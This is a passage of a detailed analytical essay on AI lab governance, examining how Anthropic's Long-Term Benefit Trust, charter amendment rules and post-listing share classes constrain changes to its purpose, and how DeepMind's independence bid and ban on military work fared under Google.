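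Nobody can convert the trust's shares into ordinary common shares without its consent, according to loops. The trust would also get a class vote on any amendment that harmed the special rights of its shares, but a new purpose clause would probably not trigger that vote.

The 2024 charter also had stricter voting rules for some amendments. By AI Lab Watch's account, these covered changes to the Class T provisions and to the amendment rules themselves, but not to Article III, which contains the purpose. The trust's powers were therefore harder to change than the purpose the trust exists to serve. Anthropic can change its purpose with a majority of the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes, unless a private agreement with investors adds another requirement.

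If Anthropic's founders and investors wanted to replace the purpose with "to build useful AI products", four trust appointees could refuse to propose the amendment, and the other shareholders could not remove them without cause. The purpose would be safe as long as the trustees kept choosing directors willing to refuse. In October 2026, only three appointees were in place, so the trust would first have had to fill the empty seat. Otherwise, the chief executive could have broken the tie in favor of the change.

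### The purpose changed before the trust had a vote

Anthropic has changed its purpose clause once. Willison (2026) compared copies of its charter that Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the earliest, from 2021, the company was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

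The date of the change is not public, but it must have come no later than the 2023 amendment that created the Class T shares, because that version already had the new wording. The trust held no shares until then, so it had no vote. The change would have needed the ordinary approval of the board and shareholders, plus any consent that Anthropic's early investors had negotiated.

The change was modest and arguably favored safety. A company could claim to meet the old purpose by releasing useful technology quickly, while the new wording at least directs attention to the long term. Both versions use the word "responsibly" without defining it.

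The clause had not changed again by the time of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company also describes its mission in wording that is not in the clause, such as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI" in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Managers can reword a description like this without asking shareholders or the trust.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic deliberately left ways to change the trust. Its lawyers describe three:

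1. The trustees and the shareholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This was possible only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of shareholders makes the change without the trustees.

Anthropic calls the third a "failsafe". It reasoned that people rarely get a new kind of institution right the first time, and that trustees who choose their own successors might otherwise entrench a mistake. The required supermajority rises over time because Anthropic expected to need less experimentation as the stakes grew.

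The approval thresholds for amending the trust's provisions were unknown until Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter. An amendment required approval from 75% of the board and a shareholder vote by one of two routes. Neither route counted non-voting preferred shares, and one of them, a combined vote, also excluded the trust's own shares.

| Shareholder vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
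|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of the Series A shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A shares, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules. Until November 2025, simple majorities of three groups were enough.

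The rules protect the trust better against investors alone than against investors and founders acting together. Since November 2025, investors acting without the founders have needed 85% of the votes, so founders who together held more than 15% could stop them. If the founders joined the investors, the separate votes would be much easier to win. The trust is therefore weakest when the founders have lost interest in the mission, which is when it would be needed most.

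The board requirement is harder to reconcile with a failsafe. On a board of five, 75% approval requires four directors, so any two could block an amendment. Once the trust had elected three directors, they could have stopped shareholders from amending the charter to weaken the trust.

After Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026, loops found nothing in it that lets other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share requires the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Stein-Perlman had similarly read the charter in 2024 as keeping the Class T shares in existence until their holder agreed to convert them. He thought this reading "seems crazy", given what Anthropic had written about a failsafe.

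Both accounts can be right if the failsafe is in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees. Shareholders might be able to use that agreement to dissolve the trust, replace the trustees or change their instructions without amending the charter. Whoever then controlled the Class T share could consent to its conversion. Requiring the trust's consent would then offer little protection against a supermajority of shareholders.

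The charter implies that the trust is also party to a second contract, a voting agreement with other shareholders. As loops points out, this agreement might commit the trust to appoint directors in a particular way. If so, the trustees might not be entirely free to choose even the four directors.

Outsiders could not check either possibility, because for three years Anthropic published neither agreement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 the company included a trust agreement in the documents for its stock market listing. An agreement prepared for a listing may differ from the one that previously governed the trust, particularly as Anthropic was also creating Class F shares for its founders and Class E shares for employees.

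### Whether the trust is powerless

In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written in May 2024 before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might have no real power. Investors could apparently overrule or abolish it, and a few large ones, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to assemble the votes. He suggested that the threat alone could keep trustees from doing anything investors disliked. He also thought Anthropic's secrecy was a bad sign, because he could hardly imagine how publishing the voting thresholds would hurt the company unless they were embarrassing.

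Some of his concerns have since weakened:

- He had worried about a clause that lets the company and certain long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He reported the explanation without having verified it.
- After studying the thresholds, he tentatively judged them "super reasonable", although he still could not work out who held the votes.
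- Amazon and Google probably have less voting power than their investments suggest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, "primarily strategic business partners" hold its non-voting Class N shares.

His point about the threat still holds after these corrections. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School accept that investors can put pressure on the trust, but think this is a strength. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports their view that a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried expects trustees to "back off" if investors strongly object, so they can push the company in a direction, but not too far. He argues that guardians whom nobody can remove may harm both investors and the mission, and cites OpenAI's 2023 board as one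 example.

Fried's argument is persuasive about trustees who act rashly. It is less reassuring about a decision that is right but very expensive, such as delaying a model for a year, because investors would have the same reason to object. Stein-Perlman accepted that some other group might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately. He mainly wanted the public to know the terms.

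Readers of his post raised a more basic doubt about whether Anthropic's board had much power over its managers and staff. One argued that Amazon and Google would never have invested billions if they thought the company might pause for months or years. Another replied that investors might consider a pause unlikely, or accept the risk for a large expected profit. Their investment is therefore weak evidence about what the trust could do. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is better evidence for the doubters. Even if Anthropic's trust replaced a majority of the board, the new directors would still need the staff to stay.

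### Appointments and vacancies

The trust's record consists almost entirely of appointments, and it has often been slow to make them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic names the first trustees: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson |
| Autumn 2023 | The trust is due to elect its first director |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves the trust |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves the trust |
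| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the election of Kreps as a director |
| January 2026 | Bahl and Robinson leave; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves the board |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins the trust |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the trust to work for Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins the trust, leaving one seat vacant |

The trust's first director joined the board more than six months late, without a public explanation. The trust was probably also late in appointing a majority of the board. It had gained the right to a third seat more than a year before Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, but when they left, Shah thanked them for appointing "board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings" and mentioned nobody else. The right to appoint directors has no effect until the seats are filled, so the delays gave Anthropic's founders and investors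 more control than the charter required.

Vacancies also concentrate power. Just before Stubbs joined, three of the five trustee seats were filled. If a simple majority of the sitting trustees can act, two people could have chosen four of the seven directors of a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May.

The trustees' expertise has also shifted. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, and Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Both had left within a year. By October 2026 the trustees were Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an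 AI safety body".

This need not be a serious weakness. Trustees choose directors rather than evaluate models, and people who have run large institutions may be good at judging character. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. But trustees without a background in AI safety depend more on what Anthropic's managers tell them, and may find it harder to tell whether a candidate for the board would resist those managers on important decisions.

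Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer about seven months after joining the trust, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The move raises a question about independence, although there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. A rule against owning shares does not remove the incentive to please a possible employer, and a waiting period between the two roles would reduce that incentive.

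The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a decision. Anthropic never expected it to intervene in ordinary business, and the trustees may have changed plans by privately advising the company's leaders. They also comment publicly at the end of the company's annual report on its public benefit. It is unclear from this record how the trustees would respond if Anthropic's leaders rejected their advice on something important.

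### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has changed some of its most specific safety promises, those in its Responsible Scaling Policy, without amending its purpose. The policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, a third version replaced that promise with a weaker, more conditional one. Anthropic argued that pausing would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

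This is a published policy, so changing it needed no shareholder vote. The trust's role was to be consulted and to monitor. An earlier update, quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, promised the trust enough oversight of the policy's implementation "to identify any areas of non-compliance". That helps if Anthropic breaks its own rules, but if the board relaxes the rules first, the trustees have no violation to report.

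The trustees could replace the directors who approved a weaker policy, but this would be a drastic response to a single decision and would probably come after the policy had taken effect. If the charter had given the Class T shares a right to approve changes to the policy, the trust could have refused the new version without removing anyone.

Whether the change counts as mission drift depends partly on Anthropic's reasoning. If a pause by one company would only let less cautious companies take the lead, dropping the promise could serve "the long term benefit of humanity". But a promise to pause is useful only when the company has a reason not to pause, and competition was always going to be the main reason. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. The purpose clause is broad enough to allow either policy, so a shareholder would have had little chance of enforcing the original promise in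 court.

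## Anthropic's share classes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing did not change the company's purpose, but it changed who can alter it. A single special share now gives seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust still chooses four of the seven directors. A new purpose needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the founders and the trust can each block one. However, the trust may not be able to keep blocking a change that both the founders and the staff want.

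### The five classes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed two days before trading began, describes the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. It also sets out five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds detail on who holds them.

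| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders, who have about 240 million shares each | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |
| F | One share, held by the co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the seats the trust does not fill | None |
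| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | None |

Buying stock gives investors very little say. They paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares, based on figures Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed. The company was still planning to sell 825 million shares on 17 November. The larger sale did not reduce the founders' share of general votes, because new stock cannot dilute Class F.

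Investors also lost the right to elect their own director, which holders of voting preferred shares had before the listing. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not fill, so the founders can choose all three directors.

### How seven founders vote one share

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Founder LLC belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic still calls him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

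A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC decides how it votes. Fewer people can therefore direct the share as founders leave.

| Founders in the LLC | Founders needed to direct Class F |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| Fewer than 3 for 90 days | The share lapses |

If the founders cannot form a majority, the LLC's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A charter amendment ordinarily needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so the result can depend on Class A turnout. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three over a new purpose, while 60% of the Class A votes cast favor it. Class F then contributes about 30 percentage points in favor. If every Class A holder votes, Class A adds another 30 points and the change passes with 60%. If holders of only 60% of the Class A shares vote, Class A adds 18 points and the change fails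 with 48%.

Three founders who want to protect the purpose cannot do so by refusing to agree with the rest, because a deadlock passes the decision to the Class A holders. The founders' Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, could tip a close vote if they count toward the proportions.

Once Class F lapses, Class A holders cast all the votes in the general vote. The board then divides into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This slows a hostile buyer, who would have to win successive elections to replace the directors chosen by the general vote, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

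### Taking a new purpose through the steps

Suppose Anthropic wanted to replace its purpose with "to build useful AI products". Under Delaware's default rules, the amendment would go through these steps:

1. The board approves the wording and recommends it to shareholders. At a full meeting of seven directors, this takes four votes.
2. The shareholders vote. A majority of all outstanding votes is enough, and Class F supplies 50.1% by itself.
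3. Any class with a special right over the purpose clause votes separately.
4. The company files the amendment in Delaware.

A majority of the founders can block an amendment at the second step without a consent right, because all the other shares together carry 49.9% of the vote. This protection against investors is new. Before the listing, the founders had to hold or gather enough ordinary votes to defeat an amendment. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power.

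The trust has no vote at the second step, so it depends on its directors at the first step. A new purpose would not affect the trust's right to elect directors, so the trust would get a separate vote at the third step only if the charter gave it one.

Whether employees can veto a change of purpose depends on what Class E covers. Anthropic mentions only "certain limited matters" on the cover of the prospectus, and Popular AI refers to "specified protections". Neither description makes clear whether the purpose clause is included. If it is, employees could block a new purpose even if the founders and every director supported it. Otherwise, they would have only the informal power to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

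In the October draft, Anthropic planned to authorize Class E when it completed the offering, just after issuing the founders' share. In the November draft, it moved the authorization to immediately before completion, so that both classes would be in place when the public became shareholders.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through Class F, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If so, the trust can keep blocking a new purpose only while either the founders or the employees support the block.

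An ordinary charter amendment would not be enough to overrule the trust. To remove the trust's right to elect directors, the founders would first need a resolution from the board, where the trust's appointees hold a majority. The trust would then get its own class vote, because the amendment would harm a special right of its share. For Mowshowitz's reading to be correct, there must be another way to overrule the trust. The charter might already let Class F and Class E end Class T if both vote to do so, or the trust agreement might let the same two groups dissolve the trust or replace its trustees.

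Shareholders can probably still change the trust without the trustees' agreement, since Anthropic has always intended a large enough supermajority to be able to do so. The founders hold more than half of the general vote, so outside investors can no longer form a supermajority, and Anthropic had to decide who could use this failsafe after the listing. Employees are an obvious choice if the company did not want the founders to hold it alone. The filing also provides for the possibility that Class T ends or changes hands. According to KSL, the company explained this as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

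That evidence supports the existence of an override better than it supports Mowshowitz's account of who can use it. Either the Class E article in the charter or the trust agreement that Anthropic filed with its prospectus would settle the matter. The required share of employee votes also matters, because popular founders could win a simple majority much more easily than 85%.

The employees' vote would protect the trust best if the founders had lost the confidence of their staff. It would do little in a case like OpenAI's in November 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. The founders who manage Anthropic also influence who is hired and fired, and so who can vote as an employee.

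After removing the trust, the founders would still need new directors, a board resolution and a general vote to change the purpose. If Class F then elected the whole board, the founders could probably get all three without the employees. So if employees helped remove the trust in a dispute over one safety decision, they might also be removing the only body able to stop a later change of purpose.

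Anthropic planned for the possibility that Class T could pass to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", KSL reports. This would stop a new holder from ordering directors to ignore the purpose. But directors already have to weigh the purpose named in the charter, and amending that purpose would change what they have to weigh.

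### If the founders want a new purpose and the trust objects

To propose the amendment, the three directors chosen by the founders' vote would need just one of the trust's four appointees to vote with them. If one did, the trust could remove that director before the shareholders met, and the new majority could probably withdraw the proposal.

If October's vacancy among the trust's directors were still unfilled after the listing, and chief executive Dario Amodei still had his tie-breaking vote, a three-three split would let him decide whether to send the founders' proposal to a vote that the founders control. The trust can prevent this by filling the seat.

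If the four directors held firm, the founders could ask the staff to help overrule the trust. They would have to explain publicly, or at least to thousands of employees, why they wanted to remove the body they had created to protect the mission. That would be embarrassing and would give the trustees time to make their own case. The founders could also wait for new trustees, who might see the purpose differently.

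The trust could not impose a new purpose on unwilling founders either. Its directors could propose one by four votes to three, but the amendment would fail in the general vote.

### If the trust's directors want a costly safety measure

Suppose instead that the trust's four directors want to delay a model by six months and the founders object. The delay is a business decision, so the founders' 50.1% does not apply. On paper, the board can approve the delay by four votes to three, and the founders cannot vote the four directors out.

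The directors would have to hear about a dangerous model in time to stop its release. The prospectus gives the trust and its trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, so the trustees can act only by advising the company and choosing directors. Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an "explicit mandate" to leave the release of a dangerous model to the board. Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing the company, so the directors could still insist on deciding. But unless management has to ask the board, the chief executive may release the model before the directors can step in.

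Such a question would naturally come up in the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are trust appointees with experience of large organizations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would need help from outside experts or candid staff to challenge the founders' technical judgment.

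If the chief executive refused to carry out the delay, the four directors could dismiss him. They would then face the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors in 2023, and the founders and employees might also have a formal way to overrule the trust that backs them. Anthropic's directors would be in a stronger position if they had already built support among the staff. A six-month delay with a published safety case would also be easier to defend than an unexplained firing.

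Financial pressure could influence the outcome without a shareholder vote. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which the company might miss if it delayed a model. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) calculates that $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained available after the listing. Anthropic could probably survive without it, having raised about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. But Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and Anthropic needs growing revenue to pay for them.

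### Founder control as a shield and as a risk

Anthropic says the founders should have control because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Public shareholders may want faster releases or higher profits, and a new group of investors could buy enough shares to demand them. Class F greatly reduces both problems.

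In the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis cited Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example of how profit and the public good can conflict. Twitter's directors agreed to sell for $44 billion and then sued Musk to make him complete the purchase. A similar bidder for Anthropic would need the trust's directors to approve a merger and the founders to vote for it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, those directors could weigh the public benefit as well as the price.

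Class F also makes it easier for the founders to give their money away. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock. A founder with 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, would have about $4 billion left after keeping the pledge. If votes came only from ordinary shares, each donation would weaken the founders' control, so they might delay giving. With Class F, they could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over Class F. They may also still influence some of the shares they donate, since Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the stock of two charities.

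The returns of companies with similar structures are weak evidence of whether this protects a mission. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That is somewhat reassuring for investors, but strong companies are better able to insist on founder control, and a company can make its shareholders rich while neglecting the public.

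The argument against Class F is that it protects the mission from everyone except the founders. Investors could once have voted down a new purpose that the founders wanted, but now they can do so only if the founders are deadlocked or the share has lapsed. Four of the seven founders can decide the general vote, and two of the seven are siblings who serve as chief executive and president. Nasdaq's rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board, and the company has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

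In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. The experiment would be hard to stop because Class F has no fixed end date and the founders could defeat any amendment to remove it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the same is true of relying on seven founders.

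Founder control is a good defense against investors pushing Anthropic away from its purpose. Investor pressure is the more immediate danger, because investors have just put in tens of billions of dollars and the founders have spent years arguing that AI is dangerous. But the founders' views may change, and they may come to see commercial success as the best way to serve humanity. The trust is the main protection against that, so it matters a great deal whether the founders and employees can overrule it. Letting the trust veto changes to the purpose clause would have guarded more directly against a change in the founders' views, while barely weakening their protection from the market.

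### Reports and lawsuits

Anthropic's first Public Benefit Report, published in 2026, gives outsiders more than Delaware law requires. It is public and annual, and it ends with comments from the trustees. If the trustees ever criticized a decision there, staff and investors would learn that the company's leaders had a serious problem.

The report cannot force Anthropic to change course. The company's directors choose the objectives and how to measure success, and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A useful report would describe occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue for safety, or chose not to, and record whether the trustees agreed.

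Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and carry no votes on the company's purpose. The fund could do a great deal of good, but its charitable spending does not show whether Anthropic develops AI responsibly.

The listing allowed ordinary investors to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit. Before it, shareholders needed 2% of Anthropic to sue, a stake worth about $19 billion at the company's May valuation. Shareholders in a listed company need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offer price. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could afford that. They would still have to win under Delaware's standard for balancing decisions, which is lenient towards directors. If the board and the founders had validly adopted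 a new purpose, the court would judge the directors' later decisions against that purpose.

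## DeepMind's failed attempt to gain legal independence from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2010. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article from The Economist's magazine 1843. Unlike Anthropic's founders, who kept a majority of the general vote when their company listed, DeepMind's founders kept no votes after the sale. They could only argue with Google, resign, or try to hold it to its promises.

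Under British law, shareholders with 75% of the votes can rewrite a company's articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter, and a simple majority can remove a director. Unlike in Delaware, the board doesn't have to propose the amendment first. Google owned all of DeepMind, so if DeepMind's articles had committed it to developing AI safely, Google could have deleted the commitment with one signed resolution, unless someone else had been given a share with the right to veto the change.

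### What Google promised in 2014

Accounts of the sale mention two conditions, an ethics board and a ban on military use. The sale agreement is not public, and the evidence for its terms is uneven.

The first press reports of the ethics board relied on unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, and a 2014 news report archived by News Sniffer repeated their claim. Two years later, Hassabis confirmed to the Guardian that the board existed, saying, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." The article is preserved in a blog post, *Deep Mind* (2018). The newspaper had asked about the board repeatedly since the sale, and this was the only on-the-record answer it received. DeepMind would not say who the members were or what they discussed.

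Control of the board is less certain. Futurism's *Internal Safeguards* relays 1843's report that Hassabis and his original team, rather than Google, controlled it, and that the purpose was to make sure AGI was used responsibly. Most of 1843's interviewees spoke anonymously. If they were right, the founders had something close to a consent right over AGI, though nobody had yet built it.

The military condition has better support. Hassabis described it in interviews after the sale. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, an AI researcher who left the company that year, calls it an "explicit promise" that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. Turner wrote as a critic and had no part in the sale. The exact wording is still unknown, as is whether the promise had an end date.

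DeepMind had also repeatedly promised never to share patient data with Google. In 2018, it announced that Google would take over Streams, its app for nurses and doctors, which several British hospitals used. MIT Technology Review wrote in *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* that DeepMind seemed to be weakening that commitment.

### The plans for a separate company

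DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent structure. The Wall Street Journal's Parmy Olson revealed the talks in May 2021, after they had failed. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists two of the options from that story: a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofits use.

The proposed structures would have moved the votes to different people. In a partial spinout, Google would have kept some of the shares, and its power would have depended on how many votes those shares carried. A British nonprofit is usually a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The members elect the directors, and changing the articles takes 75% of the members' votes. If independent trustees had been the only members, they would have held all the votes in Google's place, and Google could have influenced the company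 only through its money and contracts.

Olson's later book, *Supremacy* (2024), describes a plan for a "global interest company" with a public-interest purpose and independent trustees. Turner calls the proposed board "semi-independent", which suggests Google would have kept some say.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused to give DeepMind legal independence. Google had clear commercial reasons. It was paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Techyes' copy of an article in The Verge. If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have kept paying but lost the right to decide what happened to the results. Google also had little to lose by refusing, because it already owned everything the founders were asking for.

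The talks ended in late April 2021. Google executives were to make up most of the ethics board that would review DeepMind's work, so the founders ended up with less than 1843 reported they had in 2014. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its work (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind.

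### The ban on weapons work

Google's own limits on military AI came from its staff. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google gave up the work. It then published AI principles that listed "applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year Google also dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

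On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He had sold DeepMind eleven years earlier on condition that its technology stay out of military hands. The principles were a published policy, so changing them did not require a shareholder vote. It is not publicly known who gave the final approval.

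He defended the new approach at a staff meeting in January 2026, saying he was "very comfortable" with it and that Google had a duty to work with democratically elected governments, according to Claw Times. Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice president, told the same meeting that the test was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Turner objects that a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance so that it cannot argue its way out later. He is right that the two approaches differ in practice, because employees can point to a contract that breaks a ban on weapons but would struggle to prove that executives weighed benefits and risks wrongly.

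In April 2026, Google signed a deal that let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to Turner, the contract's language on what the AI "should not" be used for does not bind the Pentagon.

### Who could have enforced the promise

Google's promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use did not stop that deal. If the promise was a term of DeepMind's sale to Google, it had the same weaknesses as any private contract.

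| Form of the promise | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A term of the sale | The sellers, and anyone else the contract gives rights to | Google and the sellers, by agreement |
| A clause in DeepMind's articles | In practice, only Google | Google alone |
| The same clause, with a special share for an outside trust | The trust | Google, with the trust's consent |
| Google's published AI principles | Nobody | Google's management |

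The sellers were poorly placed to enforce Google's promise not to put DeepMind's AI to military use. DeepMind's early investors had made a 5,000% return and had no further stake in the company. The founders worked for Google, so they would have had to sue their own employer, and Suleyman left in 2022. A court can order a company to keep a promise not to do something, but only if someone with rights under the contract asks. The people most likely to suffer from military use of AI had no such rights.

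The promise also became harder to apply after DeepMind merged with Google Brain. It covered DeepMind's technology, but Google's main AI model, Gemini, comes from the merged unit, which includes former Google Brain staff. Google could therefore argue that the promise never covered Gemini. If Hassabis had a right to enforce the promise, he could also waive it, and his support for the new principles suggests he might have done so.

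Writing the promise into DeepMind's articles would not have been enough, because Google held all the votes and could amend them. The promise needed someone outside Google, with no job or money at stake, who had a permanent right to enforce it. A sale contract can set this up, as Ben & Jerry's tried to do with a mission board that remained after its founders gave up ownership.

### What the staff have tried

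The contract did not help employees restore the limits, so they tried to do it themselves. Time magazine reported that nearly 200 employees, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking its leaders to end military contracts. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). Larger efforts followed in 2026.

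| Date in 2026 | Action | Support | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | Petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose an unrestricted Pentagon deal | About 250 signatures | Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but the deal went ahead |
| April | Letter asking Pichai to refuse classified contracts | More than 600 signatures | Google signed the deal |
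| May | Request to recognize two unions, the CWU and Unite | 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind | Google declined and offered mediated talks |
| November | Application to a government committee for a ballot | For the committee to judge | Staff expect a ballot within months |

The 98% result that Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* comes from a vote of union members only, so it is limited evidence of support among the roughly 1,000 London staff the unions want to represent. According to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*, the organizers asked Google to restore the ban on weapons and mass surveillance, set up independent ethics oversight and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds.

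Google's answer addressed none of these. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes the company as declining to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a binding ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union officer complaining that managers had treated the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

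The unions could win the ballot and still have no formal say over a military contract, let alone over Google's principles. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that management argues employees can negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts they work on. The law largely supports management's position. When the committee imposes recognition on an employer, the default subjects for bargaining are pay, hours and holidays, and anything more needs the employer's agreement.

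Some employees resigned instead. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also published her employment agreement, which barred her for life from criticizing DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change that clause for existing contracts. As at OpenAI in 2024, bad publicity led the company to reconsider its limits on what former staff may say, but it has not yet changed Google's position on the military contracts.

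### Whether influence can replace a veto

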